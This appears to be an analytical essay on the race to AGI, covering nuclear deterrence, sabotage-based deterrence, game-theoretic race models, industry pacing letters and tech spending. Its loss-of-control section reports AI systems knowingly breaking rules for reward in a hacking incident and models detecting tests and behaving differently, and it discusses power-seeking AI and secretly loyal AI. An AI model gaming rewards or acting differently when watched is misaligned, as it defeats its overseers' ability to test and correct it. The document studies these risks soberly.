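The same history shows that experts can misjudge which inventions will matter in war. In the 1890s and 1900s, experts expected electric rays that would destroy whole armies. Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer and one of the best-informed people in the field, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever". When the British government later asked the physicist Robert Watson-Watt about a rumoured German death ray, he dismissed it and recommended work on detecting objects by radio, which became radar.

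### Whether AI could defeat nuclear deterrence

North Korea has 2 percent of China's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade. Fearon uses this example to show that wealth and conventional strength no longer give a country the ability to conquer others. The AI leader's main ways around nuclear deterrence are a disarming first strike and missile defence.

A disarming strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and underground stores at nearly the same time, and the attacker could not rehearse it under real conditions. Suppose the target has 200 weapons and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying them all is about 13 percent (0.99^200), and on average two survive. Even at 99.9 percent per weapon, there is an 18 percent chance that at least one survives.

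Hacking could be more dangerous because a single attack on the command system might disable every weapon at once, so the outcomes for each weapon would no longer be independent. Fearon replies that a state can isolate the system from outside networks and authenticate orders with printed tables of random codes. He also expects any disruption to be temporary, so the attacker would have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the system recovered.

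Missile defence has a similar weakness. The defender needs near-perfect results, and the attacker can add decoys or missiles that change course unpredictably. The attacker can also deliver nuclear weapons without missiles. Russia has worked on Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, apparently in part because it feared American missile defences. A state could also smuggle small bombs into an enemy's cities, as traffickers smuggle drugs. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, Russia could move its missile submarines to Lake Baikal, out of reach of anti-submarine forces.

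Fearon's argument is convincing when the leader is a few months ahead and faces a well-prepared nuclear power. It is less reassuring for the many countries without nuclear weapons, which could end up in Iraq's position unless an ally protected them. It also assumes that defenders have time to respond, and a rival years behind might not know which countermeasures it needed.

Fearon admits that his argument would fail if AI could reliably control people's minds, and he doubts that anyone can usefully discuss a superintelligence defined as beyond our understanding. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung object in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that a threat can be hard to conceive of and still be likely, as viruses were before modern medicine. Their objection is a fair reason not to rule out a decisive weapon, but it gives no way to estimate how likely one is.

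### How far ahead is far enough

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that the first country to reach AGI is less likely to gain a decisive advantage than supporters of a race believe. They imagine AI improving through numbered levels and suggest that dominance may depend on the size of the gap, so that a country at level 30 could dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Supporters of a race, by contrast, often assume that at some level, a lead of one level is enough to defeat any rival.

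Such a lead would be hard to build because a rival could steal the model's weights. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a scale of five security levels, where level five means a company can withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. They put the leading companies at level two or three and doubt that quick fixes over a few months could raise them to four or five.

A rival that can't steal the AI might destroy the equipment it depends on. Sabotage or a missile could stop work at a data centre almost immediately, and a state that feared subjugation would have a strong reason to try. The leader has to prevent both theft and attack until its lead is decisive, and a rival needs only one of them to succeed. Theft would make premise 2 false, and an attack would make premise 5 false, that rivals neither pre-empt the leader nor combine against it.

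### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think threats of sabotage could prevent a race from ending in domination. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If one state makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. A state that expects this has little to gain from trying.

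They present MAIM both as a description of how great powers would already behave and as something governments should make more stable. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned an AI lead into an insurmountable advantage.

*Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, by Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reviews the debate and lists the attacks a threatened state might make, from most to least likely: cyberattacks on training runs, covert sabotage of data centres or their power supply, assassinations of researchers, conventional missiles, and nuclear weapons. Delaney then splits the prediction into three claims, assuming that the United States leads and China responds. He makes each claim's probability conditional on the claims before it.

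| Claim | Delaney's probability | A reason to believe it | A reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | 70% | A small lead could grow fast once AI does the research | Nuclear weapons might still protect China |
| China's attacks then delay American AI by at least six months | 60% | No American promise would bind a country that later became dominant | China may fear retaliation, or expect to catch up |
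| The United States backs down | 60% | Americans care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominance | Development could continue in hardened or scattered data centres |

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25 percent. The same figures imply a 17 percent chance that China attacks successfully and the United States refuses to back down (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4). The policy could therefore fail by causing a war as well as by failing to deter. These probabilities are one researcher's judgement, but even this sympathetic reviewer does not assume the deterrent would work.

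One difficulty is that rivals can see new data centres from space, but not a better training method or an unreleased model. Delaney expects Chinese spies to notice a takeoff that lasts months or years, though they might miss a sudden breakthrough. Weak security would help them, so he suggests that supporters of MAIM should not aim for the highest level of cybersecurity. But weak security also lets rivals steal the model. If the leader improves its security, theft and cyberattacks become harder, and a frightened rival has more reason to consider missiles.

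It is also unclear when a rival should act. A nuclear attack is a distinct event, whereas AI improves gradually, and a leader can add chips and automate research a little at a time. METR estimated that Anthropic was already progressing about twice as fast as before, and nobody has agreed whether a twofold, fivefold or twentyfold speedup would justify an attack. Delaney replies that vague limits can still deter. Russian pilots don't know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot them down, but the possibility restrains them. A state could also start with minor sabotage to show its limits.

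Minor sabotage could escalate, because AI data centres also support ordinary business and military work, and an attack on them could look like the start of a wider war. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) think that non-nuclear options make an attack more likely, because a government may believe it can keep the conflict limited. That belief could be wrong, and neither side can test it in advance.

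### Whether rivals would attack

Katzke and Futerman argue that if states are rational and superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, a state can race without a serious risk of war in only three cases: its rivals don't understand what is at stake, its project stays secret, or its rivals think they can win. They doubt that a project of this size could stay secret, and the argument for racing rests on the assumption that states understand the stakes. That leaves the third case, a close race in which the leader cannot be sure of finishing first.

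The premises conflict because a large and obvious lead makes dominance more plausible but also gives rivals the strongest reason to attack. When the race is close, as it was in 2026, rivals have less reason to attack and the leader is less able to dominate them. Premises 1, 2 and 5 can still all hold if the leader pulls ahead too quickly for rivals to respond, or if rivals misjudge what is happening.

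Misjudgement could also cause an unnecessary attack. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND and Perry World House collection, emphasises that leaders act on what they believe about AI, whether or not it is true. A government might strike to prevent a disarming attack that Fearon considers impossible. Mueller suggests that the leading country could make attacks less likely to succeed, threaten retaliation, or reassure rivals, for example by sharing technology. He adds that China might not want to attack, because it could let the United States do the expensive work, steal the results and put them to better use.

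The other contributors disagree about whether a faster race would be more dangerous. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger lies in the period before AGI, when states can't judge each other's abilities and may assume the worst. She would shorten that period through fast and fairly open development, and hopes that AGI could then help governments foresee how a crisis might escalate. Miles Brundage expects speed to make developers careless about safety and security. Kreps's argument holds only if rivals can see at least each other's test results and computing power. Companies now keep some of their best models and research methods to themselves, so a faster race without that openness could make developers careless and still leave states unable to judge each other's abilities.

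Their forecasts also differ. Kreps put full AGI 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. Progress in 2026 has been closer to Brundage's forecast, though AI agents still fail at many research tasks.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose a form of cooperation that rivals might accept, in which a "cartel" of leading states and companies would make military AI visibly different from civilian AI, perhaps with distinct hardware or verifiable watermarks. Inspectors can count missiles, but without such a difference they would have to look into a country's military and commercial secrets to check how it uses AI. Companies would have a commercial reason to join if governments paid more for compliant systems. The proposal would not prevent one member from gaining a lead in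 civilian AI and later converting it to military use.

Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, doubt that preventive war is likely at present. Many policymakers still regard superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear power over apparently harmless research. That could change if one side's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion. The United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is already a possible cause of war with China. They also see no sign that China is yet set on racing to superintelligence, so an American race could provoke China into joining it.

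### If the builder cannot control its AI

Rendall and colleagues warn that a rival might overtake a country that enters the race, that the race might start a war, and that people might lose control of the AI. Earlier arms races did not carry the last of these dangers. If people lost control of the AI, whoever built it would not have won. Premise 6 of the argument assumes that people keep control.

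Katzke and Futerman point out that anyone who races for military reasons already believes that the AI could defeat a superpower's armed forces. If they are right, an uncontrolled AI would also threaten the country that built it. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is, but they add that it is most likely when capability rises very rapidly, and that only such a rapid rise would give a decisive advantage. A faster research loop can therefore make premise 3 more likely and premise 6 less likely.

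Control of an AI could fail because developers train it by rewarding its behaviour and can't be sure why it behaves that way. Many different goals could produce the same good behaviour in training but lead to different behaviour later. The AI could cause harm without being conscious or hostile, since more power and resources would help it achieve almost any goal. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

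Two recent findings suggest that control is already imperfect. Rendall and colleagues report that AI systems have knowingly broken rules in pursuit of reward, citing investigations by METR and OpenAI into a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI and the model-hosting company Hugging Face. They also cite OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra as evidence that leading models can often detect when they are being tested, and say that these models sometimes behave differently as a result. This second finding makes good test results less reassuring, because a model might behave well only when it detects a test. Neither finding shows that today's models would try to take over.

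Optimists reply that progress in AI can make it easier to control. Researchers can learn more about powerful systems by studying them than by guessing from weaker ones, and capable AI could do much of the safety research itself. OpenAI once planned to build an automated alignment researcher for this purpose, and Google DeepMind also hopes to use AI to improve human oversight. Aschenbrenner adds that a country with a comfortable lead could delay for six months or devote more of its computing power to safety.

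Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that better AI helps with safety, but they think a race would waste much of the benefit. If racing doubles the speed of development, developers have half as long to use each generation of AI to work out how to control the next. A developer could compensate by assigning twice as much AI labour to safety, but competition pushes it to use that labour for new capabilities. Better tests don't solve the problem either if no developer is willing to stop when a model fails them.

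Aschenbrenner himself says a two-month lead would leave "no margin at all for safety". The leads between the top American companies are even shorter, and a six-month delay would use up most or all of the American lead over China. His reply to the control problem therefore depends on a much larger lead than anyone has shown in public, or on an agreement that lets several developers slow down together.

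Katzke and Futerman argue that an AI strong enough to defeat foreign armies, even if it obeyed orders, would also give whoever commanded it unprecedented power at home. The United States might beat China to superintelligence but lose its own democracy, especially if the race required the government to build the AI quickly and in secret.

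## How the belief that the winner takes all changes behaviour

Developers and governments must choose how fast to move before anyone knows how much the first to reach AGI will gain. If they believe the winner takes all, they may cut safety work and push their rivals to do the same, even if the belief is false. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show how strong the belief must be for this to happen.

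### A race between two developers

Suppose two developers compete for a prize of 100. The first to reach AGI gets a share w and the second gets the rest, so w = 0.5 is an even split and w = 1 means the winner takes all. Each developer decides, without knowing the other's choice, whether to be careful or to race by cutting safety work. A disaster leaves both with nothing. Its probability is 0.1 if both are careful, 0.2 if one races and 0.3 if both race. If only one developer races, it comes first 90 percent of the time. If both make the same choice, each is equally likely to come first. These numbers are illustrative.

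If both are careful, each expects 0.9 × 50 = 45. If both race, each expects 0.7 × 50 = 35. A lone racer expects

0.8 × 100 × (0.9 × w + 0.1 × (1 − w)) = 8 + 64w

and its careful rival expects the rest of the 80, which is 72 − 64w.

| A developer's situation | Expected payoff | If w = 0.5 | If w = 0.7 | If w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, against a careful rival | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Racing, against a careful rival | 8 + 64w | 40 | 52.8 | 72 |
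| Careful, against a racing rival | 72 − 64w | 40 | 27.2 | 8 |
| Racing, against a racing rival | 35 | 35 | 35 | 35 |

If its rival is careful, a developer does better by racing when 8 + 64w is more than 45. If its rival races, it does better by racing when 35 is more than 72 − 64w. Both conditions hold when w is above 37/64, or about 0.58. Each developer then does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and expect 35 each, although they would expect 45 each if both were careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If w is below that threshold, each does better by being careful whatever the other does.

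If the true value of w is 0.55 but both developers believe it is 0.9, they both race. The chance of disaster rises from 10 to 30 percent, and each developer's expected payoff falls from 45 to 35. If only one of them makes this mistake, the other still does slightly better by being careful than by racing (36.8 against 35), but the chance of disaster doubles for both, from 10 to 20 percent.

A race can start even if the winner takes much less than the whole prize. With these numbers, a developer that expects a 60–40 split will race. The threshold is higher if cutting safety work saves little time. For example, if a lone racer comes first only 60 percent of the time, racing is worthwhile only when w is above about 0.81.

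### Rivals, hostility and information

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built the best-known model of such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team has a random ability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI, and its s is the probability that no disaster follows. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures hostility. If e is 1, a team thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster, which is an extreme form of the belief that the winner takes all.

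Suppose every team knows the others' abilities and the leader is ahead of the second team by d. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team has to cut its own safety to just below s − d. It prefers this to losing if s − d is greater than (1 − e) × s, which simplifies to s being greater than d/e. The leader therefore can't be more careful than d/e without giving its rival a reason to overtake it. If the lead is 0.2 and hostility, e, is at its maximum of 1, s is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. With the same lead, the leader can raise s to 0.5 if e is 0.4, and can be as careful as it likes if e is 0.2 or less.

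Extra teams and greater hostility can make a disaster more likely. More surprisingly, information can too, because a team that knows it is only just ahead or just behind has more reason to cut safety than one that can't tell where it stands. The danger falls when ability matters more than cutting corners, just as it falls in the two-developer game when racing brings a smaller advantage.

The model's weakest assumption is that chance fixes each team's ability, so teams cannot spend money to move faster. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) makes the related criticism that the model leaves out the incentives behind teams' investment decisions. In practice, a firm that expects a huge prize can raise money for more chips, and its rivals then have to do the same.

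### Who enters the race

In what economists call an all-pay contest, everyone pays to compete but only the winner gets a prize. Suppose the prize is 100 and it costs 30 to take part. A team with a 20 percent chance of winning expects to get back only 20, so it stays out. A high cost and a single prize therefore keep the number of competitors small, which should reduce the danger in a model like Armstrong's.

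A second prize attracts more teams. If losers have technology they can sell for 15, the same team expects 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 15 = 32, so it enters. The belief that the winner takes all can therefore encourage the strongest firms to spend more and discourage the weakest from competing. A government could discourage entry by taxing the winner's profits. It could also buy AGI research on terms that reward cooperation and safety.

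The calculation assumes that teams want profit and judge their chances correctly. A founder who cares more about winning than about profit, or who thinks a 20 percent chance of winning is 50 percent, will enter anyway.

### When the catastrophe cancels out

In the two-developer game, a careful developer makes a disaster less likely. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers what happens if holding back gives no such protection. Two players are each able to deploy AGI. With probability π the system is safe and worth V, and otherwise a catastrophe costs each of them D, whoever deployed it. Deployment costs I, and the follower gets a share S of the prize. The expected payoffs are:

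Leader: (1 − S) × π × V − (1 − π) × D − I

Follower: S × π × V − (1 − π) × D

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π) × D, is the same whether a player leads or follows, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. The player prefers to lead whenever V is above I / ((1 − 2S) × π), however large D is. Tan calls the range of prizes at which players deploy even though they expect to lose by it the "suicide region".

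Suppose the winner takes all, so S is 0, and let π be 0.8, I be 8 and D be 200. A player prefers leading to following if the prize is above 10, but deployment has a positive expected value only if the prize is above 60. At a prize of 50, the leader expects −8 and the follower −40, so both want to lead. If D is 2,000, they still prefer to lead at any prize above 10, but deployment has a positive expected value only if the prize is above 510. A worse catastrophe therefore widens the suicide region without making either player less willing to race.

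Concern about safety can even speed up the race. If a player thinks its own AGI would be safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.7, leading is worth an extra 0.1 × D to it because it prevents the more dangerous deployment. With D at 200, this "saviour premium" is 20, which is more than the cost of deployment, so the player would deploy even if the prize were worth nothing. Both players can believe they are the safer one. Tan thinks Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI have justified speed in this way.

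The result assumes that if one player holds back, the other deploys at once and with the same risk. If the rival instead deploys with probability q, and otherwise nothing happens for now, waiting can be better than leading. With a prize of 50 and a D of 200, the expected loss is 8 from leading and 40 × q from waiting, so waiting is better if q is below 0.2. With a D of 2,000, the expected losses are 368 and 400 × q, so waiting is better if q is below 0.92. A worse catastrophe therefore does deter a player that has some hope of its rival holding back. Tan's argument applies to the last stage of a race, when the players have given up that hope, and is much weaker while they can still influence each other.

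### When restraint can hold

Abraham and colleagues, who work at RAND, are less pessimistic. In their model, two countries choose at the same time between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one that diverts resources from reducing risk. Only one country develops AGI, and the other adopts it later and benefits less. If the advantage of being first outweighs the perceived downside of accelerating, both countries accelerate, as in the prisoner's dilemma. If the downside is greater, both may still accelerate, but an agreement to hold back becomes stable because neither country gains by breaking it alone.

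The two-developer game behaves like this if the first racer causes most of the danger. Suppose the probability of disaster is 0.4 with one racer and 0.45 with two, and w is 0.7. Two careful developers expect 45 each, and one that races alone expects only 39.6, so both stay careful. But if one developer thinks the other is racing, it expects 27.5 from racing and 20.4 from being careful, so it races too. A developer should be careful only if it is at least 57 percent sure that its rival will be. If w is 0.8, it has to be 95 percent sure. If w is above about 0.81, it should race even if it is certain that its rival will be careful.

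A stronger belief that the winner takes all therefore makes an agreement both less attractive and harder to trust. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that the two countries could still make a workable safety pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. They would not have to trust each other, but each would need to be confident enough that the other was also restrained.

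Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries have the same information and see the same risks and benefits. This is their weakest assumption, because a government that thinks the danger is exaggerated will accelerate even if its rival is willing to hold back. Unless the two governments agree about the danger, one's promise to hold back may only make racing more attractive to the other.

### How the size of the market matters

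*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, when the same total resources are split among more firms, the industry puts more into speed and less into safety, so AGI carries a higher risk of doom when it arrives.

In their model, firms in a market above a critical size race to AGI even though they expect it to leave them worse off. In smaller markets, they expect to gain from achieving it. As in Tan's suicide region, racing at a loss can be rational if a rival's AGI would expose a firm to the same danger without giving it the prize.

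Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes AGI safer or more dangerous depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. A government that limits each firm's chips therefore can't assume this reduces the danger, because in some markets the firms would cut safety along with speed.

In the model, speed and safety compete for the same money. If better AI can do much of the safety research, as the leading laboratories hope, some spending on speed also improves safety, and the model overstates how much racing reduces it. Nobody has measured how much spending on speed improves safety, the value of w, or how much time a developer gains by cutting safety work, so a good remedy has to work for a wide range of values.

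### Sharing the prize

If a race begins because the first gets too much, one remedy is to guarantee the second a larger share. In the original two-developer game, a guarantee of a little over 42 percent to the second would make care the better choice. In Tan's model, players deploy no earlier than a planner acting for both of them would if the follower's share is at least

(1 − π) × D / (I + 2 × (1 − π) × D)

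With the numbers above, that is 45 percent when D is 200 and 49.5 percent when D is 2,000, so a more dangerous technology requires a more equal split.

Tan suggests a "windfall clause", which O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020. In the usual version, a firm promises in advance to give away part of any extraordinary profit from AI. Suppose the winner of the two-developer game takes the whole prize but has promised 40 percent of it to charity. A lone racer then expects 43.2, while two careful developers expect 27 each. Racing is still the better choice because the promise reduces every payoff by the same proportion. The clause would slow this race only if the money went to the loser, or if the developers cared about the people who receive it.

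A payment to losers also acts as a second prize, which could attract new competitors. Limiting a windfall clause to existing developers would avoid this, but it would protect them from newcomers. Enforcement is an even harder problem. A court can make a firm share its profits if the firm has only won a market, but nobody can force a firm with a decisive strategic advantage to pay. Rivals know this in advance, so a windfall clause is less credible the more the winner is expected to take.

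Tan's other remedy is to require developers to deposit money before deploying AGI, and to forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. In a winner-take-all race between two players, the deposit would have to be twice D to match the harm to both. Tan concedes that no one could pay a deposit that large for a global catastrophe, but a smaller one would still discourage some unsafe deployments.

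### Merging the projects

A merger would end the race between the two developers, since a single careful project would have no competitor and could expect 90. OpenAI's promise in its charter to help a safety-conscious rival is a mild version of this idea. More ambitious proposals would combine the West's leading developers into one project.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) tentatively concludes that combining Western AGI development into a single project would do more harm than good. A single project would reduce racing between Western companies, though its own teams might still compete. It could also pool chips and build a larger lead over China, which would give it more time to slow down later.

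But China might respond by merging its own developers, by trying harder to steal the model, or by blockading Taiwan. A large project could also be more bureaucratic and less inventive. If the government had justified the project as a way to beat China, it might find it politically impossible to pause at the crucial moment, however large the project's lead.

Forethought's main worry about a single AGI project is that it would concentrate power. Rival developers have the expertise to expose each other's malpractice and a commercial reason to sell their best systems widely. A single project would lack both checks, and a small group could more easily make its AI systems secretly loyal to that group. The project's designers could add market mechanisms and oversight, but the people in charge could later remove them.

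This is a strong objection to a merger as a remedy for racing. The race models include the risk of an accident but not what the winner does with its power. Forethought thinks regulation could restrain several competing Western projects almost as well, though Washington has so far been reluctant to regulate. A merger is easier to defend if that regulation never comes.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", describing a race in which each company and country was under pressure not to slow down unilaterally. They warned that automated research might advance faster than people could understand or control. They asked the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

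*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list, records 1,134 signatories on the first day, 267 of them anonymous. By 2 August there were 1,324, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. An early count quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* suggests that nearly 10 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with about 3 percent at OpenAI and 2 percent at Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind. The signatories were far from a majority, but many were senior. Musk's xAI, by then part of SpaceX, was notably absent.

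A week before the letter, OpenAI disclosed the hacking incident involving Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the incident forced OpenAI to pause its training, and that Altman then spoke of pacing development so that society could prepare. Tan predicts that such "warning shots" will not deter acceleration, because the winner will still take all. OpenAI's pause and the support for the letter are some evidence that a scare can change behaviour, though neither ended the race.

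### Objections to the letter

The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes the economist Christian Catalini, who asked why China would wait if American companies slowed down. The signatories had asked for an international effort partly for this reason. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that American rules could come first because they would slow China too. Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and less advanced methods to steal. This is plausible while Chinese companies rely on American models, but the more progress they make on their own, the more of its lead the United States would give up by adopting such rules.

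Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, objected that the signatories included the people in charge: "They could just stop." Anthropic had already answered this objection. In a passage that Lawfare quotes, it said a unilateral pause "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. Anthropic also feared that less cautious developers would catch up.

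The two-developer game partly supports each side. When the winner takes all and the rival is racing, a developer that becomes careful cuts the chance of disaster from 30 to 20 percent, but its expected payoff falls from 35 to 8, on a scale where the whole prize is worth 100. It should still become careful if it values avoiding a disaster at more than 270, on top of the share of the prize it would lose in one. Sinofsky's objection is therefore strongest against people who say they fear extinction. They can answer that their rivals would fill the gap or are less careful, but the saviour premium is a reason to be suspicious of the second argument, since every developer can make it.

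Other critics suspect the large companies of wanting rules that keep newcomers out. This is impossible to settle with the race models, because fewer competitors can mean both less danger and higher profits, so a sincere company and a cynical one might propose the same rules. A better test is whether the rules also burden the company that proposes them.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of human extinction from AI, thought the letter was too soft. He wanted the signatories to say that society may need the option to stop before automated research runs out of control. thezvi agreed with that wording but thought many people would not have signed it.

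### From the letter to a speed limit

In a September letter, the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws urged AI companies to coordinate, writing that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe (New York State Assembly, 2026). *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another on 12 September. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow the growth of capabilities so that work on the risks can keep up.

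*AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists the international agreements Amodei proposed, from easiest to hardest. Countries could ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. They could agree to test models before release, or set a speed limit on AI that improves itself. A substantial slowdown or pause in AI development as a whole would be hardest. Amodei argued that a speed limit "gives up relatively little strategic advantage" while greatly improving safety, but that is true only if rivals slow down as well.

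Companies that agree on a common pace may break competition law, since such an agreement can look like a cartel. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that this legal risk may deter companies from cooperating even when it would clearly reduce danger. Amodei wants the US government to grant an exemption. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects that this would let a few powerful companies in one country set the safety standards and the maximum pace for everyone. A regulator could set the pace instead, which would meet much of his objection.

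On 30 November Anthropic took a first step alone by promising that, for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model to improve future ones (Parekh, 2026, *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which sets out principles for legislation, Amodei (2026) says the law should require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic also delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks.

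The mathematician Olle Häggström is scathing about the 14 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from dangerous levels of capability. The waiting periods would then add at most 12 weeks in total, and probably less, because Anthropic can continue its research with older models while it waits. The six-week delay is a larger sacrifice because six weeks is long enough to lose a lead, as the changes of first place that autumn showed. A company that believed the next few weeks would decide everything would be unlikely to accept it.

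### What the rivals would have to check

The American and Chinese governments agreed in September to set up a channel on AI safety, as reported in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). On 19 November they agreed on "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), though the United States had tightened its chip restrictions just before the meeting. Neither agreement gives either country a way to check that the other is holding back.

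Armstrong's result about information suggests that inspectors should be careful about what they reveal. If they publish how close each side is to AGI, a country that learns it is slightly behind may cut safety to catch up. Evidence that a rival is keeping to an agreed limit on training or automated research is less likely to have this effect, and it gives a country the confidence it needs to hold back too. However, it is hard to check compliance without also learning something about capability, for example when an inspector counts chips.

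Tan expects verification to calm a race while both sides are far from AGI, because each can see that it has time. Near the end, verification could intensify the race, because a country that sees its rival about to win may deploy an unsafe system first. He therefore wants to combine verification with a guaranteed share of the prize. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, similarly argues that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. He wants the United States to be ready to threaten throttling to obtain a mutual deal. Such a threat could persuade China to negotiate, but it could also strengthen the belief that whoever comes second will be at the winner's mercy.

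## Why large technology firms pursue a lead

The belief that the winner takes all is only one reason to build the best AI. A firm may also want a lead because the best model sells for more, large firms have lower costs, customers are slow to leave, or success attracts staff and investors. None of these reasons requires AGI, so heavy spending alone doesn't prove that a firm expects the winner to take everything.

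### What the firms spend

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion on capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year before. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) adds up their forecasts for the whole year and gets $720 to $740 billion. Most of the money pays for data centres and their servers, though Amazon's figure also covers its retail business.

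| Company | Third quarter of 2026 | January forecast for 2026 | October forecast for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $51.4 billion | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | Over $140 billion (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |

The investment takes most of the cash these companies produce. Their combined free cash flow, the cash left after capital investment, was $62 billion over twelve months, down 70 percent from a year earlier. In the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. The table may also leave out some construction. Meta owns only a fifth of two data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas, which should cost $41 billion, and will rent the finished buildings from 2028 and 2029.

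Shareholders seem to have cared more about current sales than about which company had the best model. On 28 October, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the Artificial Analysis index, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported disappointing sales and slower growth in its search business. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13 percent the next day, a loss of $500 billion (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Microsoft's shares rose about 4 percent after its cloud business grew 48 percent. The comparison is rough because only selected users could try Carbon at the time.

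### What a short lead earns

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year, or halving every 3.2 months. Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one of 10- to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance, and another of 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test but only 3.2-fold on a different one.

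Suppose a model costs $4 billion to develop and earns $500 million a month, after running costs, for as long as it is the best. Then a rival matches it, the two firms split the sales evenly, and the total profit from this level of capability falls 13-fold a year. The two firms together earn about $2.3 billion after the match ($500 million × 12 / ln 13), and the original leader gets half. It recovers its $4 billion only if its lead lasted nearly six months. The rival may do better, because followers can match an existing level of capability with much less computing power. If it spent a tenth as much as the leader on development, it makes a net profit of nearly $800 million without ever leading.

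With leads as short as those of autumn 2026, such a leader would lose money on every model. Real leaders count on growing demand and the next model, which this example leaves out. According to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), price cuts and discounts lowered Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. That is only about 3 percent of what its revenue would otherwise have been, whereas a 13-fold annual fall in prices would cut the price of an unchanged capability by almost half in three months. Anthropic presumably escaped most of the fall because its customers kept moving to newer models.

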